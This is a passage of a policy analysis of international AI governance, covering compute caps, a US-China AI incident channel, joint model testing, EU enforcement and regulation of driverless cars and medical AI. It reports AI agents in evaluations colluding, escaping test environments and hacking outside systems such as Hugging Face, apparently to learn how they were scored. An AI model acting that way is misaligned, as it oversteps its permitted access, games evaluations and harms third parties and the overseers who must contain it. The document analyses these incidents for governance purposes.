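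A cheater could also spread chips across many small sites. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them. A developer that kept each site to 16 H100s, the most it could have there without declaring them, would need about 1,800 sites to do 10^26 operations in 100 days, but only 18 to do 10^24. Spreading chips out is therefore a serious threat to MIRI's limit, but a much smaller one to a limit near the frontier. Training across scattered sites is harder than training in one place because it needs so much communication between chips, and the draft would also ban research into such training.

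These calculations imply that a lower limit would prohibit more of the powerful models but be harder to verify, because verification would depend on finding equipment small enough to fit in a shipping container.

### How long a small club could hold out

No agreement can take back models that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft assumes that people will keep using these models and aims only to prevent large changes to them. Even that would be difficult, because 29 H100 GPUs could reach the draft's limit for further training in 100 days.

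Open weights also limit how long a few developers could delay the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. So if only the leading American companies stopped training new models, anyone might have models as good as theirs within about half a year. Scher and colleagues estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

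Developers that are behind may find it easier to catch up than to overtake, however, because they can learn from the leaders' products. The US government, for example, accuses Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. If the followers' progress depends on such learning, it should slow once they reach the point where the leaders stopped. Half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long the American companies would keep their lead, but the pause might delay more dangerous models for longer.

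Adding China would help more than adding any other country, because its companies are the nearest rivals and openly publish many of their models. In 2025, Scher and colleagues made a rough guess that an agreement between the two countries would hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up. An open-weight release from either country just before the agreement would shorten that period.

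The remaining developers would also be harder to find after two years. If training methods kept improving at the same rate, a run that takes 29,000 H100s today would then take about 3,200. Its data centre would draw little more than 3 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably identify. The United States and China would therefore have to use the two years to bring in other countries, or at least to control the chips those countries could buy.

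The gap between open and closed models might also widen without a treaty. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. Its leaders fear that the United States could use these models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials fear Chinese use of American ones. If both governments acted on these fears, they would slow the spread of frontier capabilities without an agreement. They would also hurt customers who rely on Chinese open models, which account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to an estimate MacCarthy cites.

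### Controlling chips without the rival's consent

The United States already uses the chip bottleneck against China through export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. These controls need cooperation from a few supplier countries but not from China. They don't require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres or limit its own training.

Export controls can reduce the number and size of the models that China trains, but they cannot keep China below the thresholds in most proposed treaties. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, public sources attribute about 1.1 million, or 5.5%, to China. If these were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for nearly 40 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each lasting 100 days. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)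 reports that Chinese models have made major advances despite the restrictions.

The controls also don't reveal what anyone does with the chips. A foreign developer may not need to import chips at all, since it can rent computing power over the internet. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would address this by making cloud companies check their customers' identities and report how much computation each customer uses.

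Export controls could help or hinder a later agreement. They limit the number of countries that can train frontier models and give the United States something to offer in return for inspections. But they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeded, the few factories that make verification practical would no longer supply everyone. Controls can also sour negotiations. When Amodei called in a September essay for both more pressure on China's chip supply and cooperation on slowing AI, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

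The MIRI draft uses the same controls to encourage countries to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another if inspectors could track the chips, but sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. Even members could buy chipmaking machines only if both the United States and China agreed. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is stricter because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a country that built its own chip factories as a member could leave the agreement and keep producing chips for many years.

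## Shared testing and incident warnings for frontier models

An incident channel is far easier for governments to accept than a cap on training, because warning a rival about an accident does not require them to stop any training. The same is largely true of shared testing, in which governments compare methods for finding out what a model can do. In Stein's terms, both are closer to coordination than to collaboration. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese port, for example, neither country would gain from China mistaking the accident for an attack and retaliating.

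Governments may still be tempted to withhold warnings, which are embarrassing and may reveal how capable a model is or which systems it can break into. But a state can tolerate a rival that sometimes fails to warn it much more easily than one that secretly trains a forbidden model, so neither side needs inspectors before signing a warning agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline on this basis in 1963, and both kept building missiles. Ordinary diplomacy was dangerously slow during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send their messages by telegraph runner, according to a 2024 Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline.

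### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Four people who attended the talks, held in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Still, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested.

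In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into computer networks alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, and they quietly revived the idea of an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from the Beijing research centre Tsinghua CISS, the two leaders agreed during the visit to launch a dialogue between their governments. They did not formalise it until September.

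American officials disagree about how seriously China takes the danger. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders still find loss of control rather abstract, because they care more about spreading AI through the economy than about being first to match human abilities in every area. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this and says Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

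The American lead in AI seems to have helped bring about the talks. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the talks for the United States, said in May that he did not think they would happen if China were ahead. A warning channel also suits China, because it would receive more warnings than it had to send. American laboratories will probably have the most alarming accidents as long as they have the most capable models.

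Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks, stayed off the agenda. The timing was otherwise poor, because twelve days earlier three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless but still attended the meeting.

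*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Trump's post from the morning of the summit, which said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Department of Justice. Still, two days later, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel.

The AI agreement between China and the United States is very short, taking up three sentences in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

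In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they were setting up a direct way to report serious incidents. VOA pointed out that he did not say whether the reporting channel was working yet. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, the two presidents were expected to settle the details in Shenzhen on 19 November.

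If they did, neither government has published them. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI that always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The most concrete result Bessent reported was an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. In early December, Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc* noted that the two sides had still not announced whether the channel was operating.

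The dialogue has proved sturdier than its 2024 predecessor, when export controls dominated the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected but did not cancel the meeting. But the dialogue has not yet required either side to give up anything it values. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. An incident channel allows it to do both, which helps explain why Washington offered one, but China may want more in return later.

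### What the channel leaves open

The two governments use different names for what the channel covers. The White House version refers to "super intelligence", or SI, and says the leaders agreed to use this term, while the Chinese version refers to AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so he probably means the same technology. But a reader could take "SI incidents" to mean only accidents with frontier models. It would then be unclear whether the United States should report a failure in a narrow system, such as a naval drone that wanders into Chinese waters.

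There is also no public definition of an incident. In September, Bessent said he wanted to start with protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. He named uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, proposes a longer list of incidents. It covers stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control.

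This list would suit a law on what companies must tell their own government better than an agreement between rivals. An American laboratory whose model weights had been stolen would probably not want the US government to tell China, which would be an obvious suspect. "Behaviour outside intended limits" is so broad that it could produce warnings every day, and officials who receive too many trivial warnings may overlook a serious one. The United States and China would probably do better with a narrower rule, under which each would report an event only if it might harm the other country or be mistaken by it for an attack.

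EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent and He are economic officials, while the people who could tell an accident from an attack mostly work in intelligence agencies, the armed forces and AI companies.

Lawfare suggests agreeing to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines instead. The US and Chinese militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A military line would save time because people already staff it. However, a call from the Pentagon might make a civilian accident look like a military matter, and China does not always answer.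 In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

Slow reporting is a further problem, because a government can only pass on what it knows. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law will allow 72 hours, the limit GCSP suggests as an international standard. Seventy-two hours may be soon enough to learn from an accident, but to stop another country from retaliating, a developer would have to tell its government within hours.

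### OpenAI's agents and a foreign victim

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had ordered the break-in, and Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents.

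A similar incident had already affected a foreign government. OpenAI says that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare programme. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had more if the model had entered one of its government's systems.

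If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, investigators there would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company that works with the US government. According to The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington could then assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack.

A phone call would help only if China had some reason to believe it, since a real attacker could also call and claim that it was an accident. Let p be the chance, before any call, that the intrusion is an attack. Let w be the chance that the other government sends a warning after a real accident, and f the chance that it sends a false one after an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after a warning is

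pf / [pf + (1 − p)w]

The formula for the chance after silence is the same, with 1 − f in place of f and 1 − w in place of w. The table uses invented figures and assumes that China starts out undecided, with p at 50%.

| Warning after a real accident (w) | False warning after an attack (f) | Chance of attack if a warning comes | Chance of attack if none comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
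| 90% | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A warning is not evidence of good faith if attackers send it as often as honest governments do. The United States could make its warning more credible by including details an attacker would want to hide, such as the accounts the agents were using and the data they had taken. It could also have OpenAI shut the agents down while Chinese investigators watched the intrusion stop.

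The last column shows a danger that a channel would create. If China expected a warning after nearly every accident, it would treat silence as strong evidence of an attack. But the silence might only mean that OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agents were doing. A channel could therefore make some crises worse unless companies report quickly. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the obstacles to the alert system, and this is probably the most important one to fix.

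A working channel would not have prevented the break-in, but China might have spent less time guessing who was responsible. China could also have used the channel to get practical help. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead. A Chinese victim would have had similar tools, but only OpenAI could have explained what its agents had been told to do or switched them off.

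When an attack uses an open-weight model, there may be nobody a government can contact to stop it. If unknown criminals ran a downloaded Chinese model on rented servers in a third country, China could truthfully tell the United States that it was not responsible, but it could not stop the attack.

A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries, including Australia. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a global alert system, to follow smaller agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* reports that on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China. More members would mean more warnings,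 but governments might also share less if dozens of others received the information.

### Testing together

Metreweli also wants agreement with China on testing and evaluation. Western governments and several others already do some of this work together. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched a network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models or support such tests. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already dropped "safety" from their names.

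The network's joint exercises have been modest. In the first, British, American and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. The second tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the network's report on the second exercise, found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that the reliability of AI judges as substitutes for human ones also varied.

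A third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. Shared methods matter because two governments cannot act on each other's results if the same model looks safe in one laboratory and dangerous in the other. Members also need to reveal little secret information to do this work, especially when the models are already public.

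The exercises have also gone smoothly because the results have no consequences yet. No member has promised to keep a model off its market if another member's institute fails it.

China was not among the founding members, so the network leaves out the only country whose developers come close to the American frontier. Its absence matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The American centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's permission. China has no access to the weights of the best American models and can only test what American companies sell to the public. China would therefore gain more from mutual access to unreleased models, and the United States would have more to lose.

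The institutes are also small. Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026) reports that Metreweli compared the £80 million annual budget of Britain's AISI with the roughly $2 trillion that companies spend on AI each year. Much of that $2 trillion pays for chips and buildings, so the comparison exaggerates the mismatch. Still, an institute this size has to choose which models to test, and sharing the work with others would let it cover more.

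### Which safety research rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) goes beyond the general worry that safety research also improves capabilities and distinguishes four risks of such exchanges. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals.

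The distinction is useful for Bessent's plan to exchange pre-release testing methods because "testing" covers things with very different risks. The table shows how the four risks apply to two examples.

| Risk | A protocol for running and reporting tests | The tasks in a secret cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities everywhere | Little | Some, if developers train on the tasks |
| Helps the rival catch up | Little | Yes, by showing which skills matter |
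| Exposes sensitive information | Little, if it leaves out results | Yes, including weaknesses a government knows about |
| Gives an opportunity to do harm | Little | Yes, if the tasks contain working attacks |

The United States and China could therefore agree on how many attempts a model gets, how much computation it may use and how testers should record a refusal, while each kept its own test tasks secret. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects cooperation to begin in roughly this way, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The Cold War offers a precedent. American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which made accidental war less likely without making Soviet missiles more powerful.

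Verification research suits international cooperation for a similar reason. A method for proving how large a training run was would be of little use to a state that only wanted a better model. It is also the research that a later cap on training would need most, which is another reason to test such methods jointly, as Daley proposes.

### Oversight before release and during training

On paper, American and Chinese rules for frontier models have begun to resemble each other. GCSP reports that a framework from TC260, the standards committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, has a separate tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP, the figure California uses. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release. The American order of June 2026 also concerns the period before release.

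GCSP takes this as evidence of agreement on the worst risks, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the documents differ so much in how binding they are. The American order is voluntary, and a laboratory's own framework doesn't bind anyone else.

More importantly, testing before release comes too late for incidents like those of June and July, when OpenAI's models got into other organisations' systems while the company was still training or evaluating them. A government that first examined a model a month before its release would have missed both incidents.

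The two governments also seem to disagree about who should watch a model during that earlier stage. Xi has called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which implies a large role for the state. The Trump administration relies more on liability. Bessent argues that laboratories are responsible for what their agents do and "can slow down anytime they want to". Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it does not give the government notice of a problem in time to warn anyone. State monitoring could, if officials were willing to report bad news to their superiors and then to a rival government.

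Neither approach lets the other country see what happens during training. An incident channel does not require that visibility, but each side would have to trust the other's system to detect accidents quickly, whether it relied on lawsuits or officials.

### Europe acts without an agreement

The European Union is already acting without a treaty. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

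The Commission can do this because the companies want to sell in Europe. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not need the American government's consent, and it can demand information that no one is obliged to share through any incident channel.

This power depends on the size of the market, so a small country could not copy it. It also would not work on a government laboratory or a developer that sold nothing in Europe. An investigation that starts months after an intrusion cannot calm a crisis as it happens, but it can change what companies do before the next one, especially if they find it easier to apply the same precautions everywhere than to treat Europe separately.

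However, the Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the inquiry. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) cites lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption applies to tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model once it was on sale in Europe, but not the experiment in which its agents first escaped.

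## Narrow systems in regulated industries

The European Union can pressure foreign AI developers because they want to sell in Europe. Regulators of cars and medical devices have had this kind of power for decades, which makes most narrow systems easier to govern than frontier models.

A government that let dangerous software into its hospitals would mainly harm its own patients, so it has little reason to agree to a safety standard and then cheat. But it has a reason to match its rules to other countries', because a company that wants to sell in 40 countries might otherwise have to repeat much the same tests 40 times, and may skip the smaller markets. In Stein's terms, this is mostly a coordination problem, though biological design tools are the dangerous exception.

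States still have to decide whose rule to adopt and how much to trust one another's regulators. The car and medical device industries have handled this differently.

### Driverless cars

Governments agree on common car rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets at the United Nations in Geneva. Officials vote on the rules, and carmakers and researchers help draft them. On 24 June 2026, after about ten years of work, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves.

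Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, explains that a manufacturer must write a "safety case", a structured argument that its car poses no unreasonable risk. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, at up to 60 km/h, in rain but not snow. It would have to describe these conditions and identify hazards, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. It would also have to show that the car can handle these hazards, using tests in simulations, on test tracks and on public roads, and that its simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.

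Auditors also check how the company manages safety. Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor them and report safety problems to the authorities. Each car must also record data that investigators can retrieve. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from European car suppliers, welcomes the common rules but warns that storing too much data would be expensive.

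The global rules for driverless vehicles set no maximum crash rate. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This flexibility helped countries with different legal systems agree on one text, but two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

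WP.29 adopted the same requirements under two agreements. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that under the first, which dates from 1958 and has 62 parties, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the second, from 1998, which has no mutual recognition. Companies in the United States and China had 8,000 robotaxis between them in 2025, so two of the most important markets are outside the mutual recognition system.

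Under the 1958 agreement, a country can easily opt out of a rule it dislikes. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to the driving regulation. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, which would take 13 countries. If it takes effect, it still does not bind a country that has objected or has said that it will not apply the rule yet. A treaty to slow an AI race could hardly let countries opt out so easily, but a country that opts out of a driving rule mostly inconveniences its own carmakers and customers.

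Mutual recognition does give manufacturers one way to cheat. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, shows that Switzerland asked in January whether authorities that receive an approved car would also have certain powers in the draft, and Britain replied that only the authority that grants the approval would have them. A manufacturer might therefore apply to the most lenient authority and then sell everywhere, which would make safety a weakest-link problem. In October, WP.29 members began a series of workshops to compare how they interpret the rules. These could reduce the problem, but they cannot force a lenient authority to change its interpretation.

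The United States voted for the rules but will probably not adopt them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations. The US road safety agency is instead revising its voluntary guidance and plans to collect comments until July 2027. China has based a mandatory national standard on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the standard was awaiting approval in June. European approval does not carry over to either country, but a company should be able to reuse much of the evidence from its European safety case in both.

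The new rules are already under pressure because some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from seeing the road to deciding what to do. Japan warned in October that it can be hard to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find out why it crashed, and proposed examining whether these systems need their own rules. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage their AI, so that they would not need a new approval for every model update. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a separate WP.29 group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

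### AI medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) asks less of its members than WP.29 does. It is a voluntary group of 12 regulators, including those of the United States, the EU, China and Russia. The regulators write common documents, and each decides whether to apply them in its own jurisdiction.

A few regulators have had a lot of influence over the forum's AI documents. American and British officials chair the working group, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026). *IMDRF publishes AI/ML guiding principles echoing US, UK, Canadian regulators* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the forum's ten draft principles for machine learning, published in 2024, were identical to a text that the United States, Britain and Canada had issued three years earlier. The forum adopted its final version in 2025.

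The principles are broad. For example, they advise manufacturers to understand what a device is for and to involve a range of experts throughout its life. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, is more detailed and covers a device from planning to withdrawal.

Suppose a company makes software that finds strokes on brain scans. Under the draft, the company should record which data it used to train each version and check whether the software works for groups of patients who were rare in those data. After hospitals start using the software, the company should watch for a decline in performance, which could happen if the patients are older than those in the training data. It should also consider that doctors may trust the software too much, ignore it, or gradually lose their own ability to read scans.

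IMDRF says this draft is neither regulation nor guidance and does not imply any convergence of national rules. What the company has to prove still depends on where it wants to sell.

Approval does not carry over automatically between regulators either. The forum instead encourages "reliance", in which one regulator uses another's assessment but makes its own decision. A small agency can save a lot of work this way and still refuse a device it considers unsafe. IMDRF (2026) reports how many of the 12 members say they apply each document.

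| IMDRF document | Apply it fully | Apply it partly | Do not apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories for medical software (2014) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Describing devices and software-specific risks (2025) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Good machine learning practice (2025) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Playbook for reliance on other regulators (2026) | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The United States and China are among the nine members that say they fully apply the machine learning principles, which suggests that rivals can agree on this sort of rule fairly easily. But members report on themselves, and it is easy to claim to follow broad principles. Fewer members fully apply the playbook for relying on one another's work. That may partly be because it is new, since IMDRF allows regulators a year or more to apply a document. But five members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, still apply the risk categories only in part,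 even though these date from 2014.

These gaps cost manufacturers money and may delay useful devices, but each country's regulator still protects patients. A regulator has less control when a device contains a general-purpose model from another company. The IMDRF draft lists changes to such models among the risks. If an American developer updated a model that hundreds of devices used, all of them could get worse at once. A regulator in Singapore could order the manufacturers to stop selling the devices, but it might have no power to inspect the developer.

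### Face recognition and other disputes about values

Regulators can write common standards for cars and scanners because they largely agree on what these products should do. They agree, for example, that cars should not hit pedestrians. Common standards for face recognition are harder to write because governments disagree about whether some of its uses are acceptable even when it works perfectly.

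Engineers can measure how often a facial recognition system matches a face to the wrong person, and states could agree on how to run the test. They could not use the result to decide whether the police should scan everyone who crosses a square. A government that tracks dissidents wants accurate matches just as much as one that looks for missing children, so a standard that reduced errors might help both.

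Even neighbours with similar political systems differ on police use of live face recognition. The EU's AI Act bans most such use in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. British police use it on shopping streets, and China uses it on a much larger scale.

A national regulator is also a weaker safeguard with surveillance systems than with medical ones, because its own government may be using the system. Other states could refuse to export the technology, but they have little else to bargain with, since governments mostly use it to watch people in their own country.

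The main attempt to settle such disputes by treaty is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The members spent two years negotiating it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention covers the whole life of an AI system and requires governments to make sure nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. They must also provide for transparency and oversight, including by telling people when content is AI-generated.

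The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

The convention does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would normally cover police use of face recognition, but a government could try to avoid its obligations by calling the cameras a national security measure. The convention requires each state to consider whether it needs to ban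 particular uses of AI but does not ban any itself, so Britain and the EU could both comply without changing their policies on face recognition.

The convention is not yet in force. It had 21 signatories by June 2026, but by late October only the EU had ratified it. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's own member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still needed. Even if enough countries ratified the convention before the end of December, it could not take effect until spring 2027. China has not signed it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

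### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending to frontier AI the model that states use to police aviation, shipping and finance. In each industry, an international body assesses countries, and other countries act on its findings.

| International body | What it assesses | What can happen to a country that falls short |
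|---|---|---|
| ICAO (aviation) | How well a state oversees its airlines and airports | Other states can ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (shipping) | Whether a state follows the shipping rules | Foreign ports can turn away or detain its ships |
| Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | A state's laws and whether they work in practice | It can end up on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious |
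| Proposed International AI Organization | A state's AI laws and its ability to enforce them | Members refuse its AI products and may stop selling it advanced chips |

ICAO sets aviation standards but does not itself stop anyone from flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country does not meet these standards. The EU and China have similar rules. Any country that wants its airlines to reach these markets therefore has a strong reason to comply, even if it cares little about safety.

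The proposal for AI would work in five steps:

1. Countries with leading developers set up AI regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. Together they create an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards.
3. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.
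5. As an optional last step, a country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a member that cheats is a burden, so each member hopes the others will do it. If every member's law already contained the restrictions, governments would have to make an effort to avoid punishing the cheat. But if one important market left, that could lead others to drop the requirement too.

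Trager and colleagues suggest licensing as one possible standard. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than a certain amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect the developers, so American companies would not have to show their methods to foreign officials. A small country that could not afford its own inspectors could ask the international organisation to carry out the inspections.

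This last service has a precedent in Kyrgyzstan, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train the country's officials after ICAO found safety problems there in 2016.

Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This supports the proposal only modestly, because states may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

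### Why frontier models are harder to certify

A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Regulators can compare a driverless car with a competent human driver, and in aviation they can draw on decades of crash investigations. There is no comparable standard for a frontier model, and Britain's AISI accepts that its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. The proposed organisation could confirm that a country had a licensing agency with trained staff, but not that the models the agency licensed were safe.

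Trager and colleagues recognise this and propose certification only once states agree on minimum standards. In the meantime, they propose that states agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit. Some standards seem within reach, such as a test of whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. But if certification starts with these, importers might feel reassured about risks that nobody has tested for.

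The speed of AI development is a second difficulty. WP.29 needed ten years to agree on rules for driverless cars, and members were discussing amendments before the rules had taken effect. The example threshold of 10^24 operations would have covered few models in 2023 but dozens by mid-2025. Trager and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold over time. To do so well, the organisation would need to know how quickly training methods were improving, information that leading developers prefer to keep secret. It might be able to estimate the rate of improvement from models' test scores and the computation they used, without learning the methods themselves.

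Countries would also have to put the faster updates into national law. A country that had to pass a new statute for every change would constantly be at risk of losing its certificate. It would probably be better for the statute to let a national agency update technical limits, and for the international organisation to check that it did so promptly.

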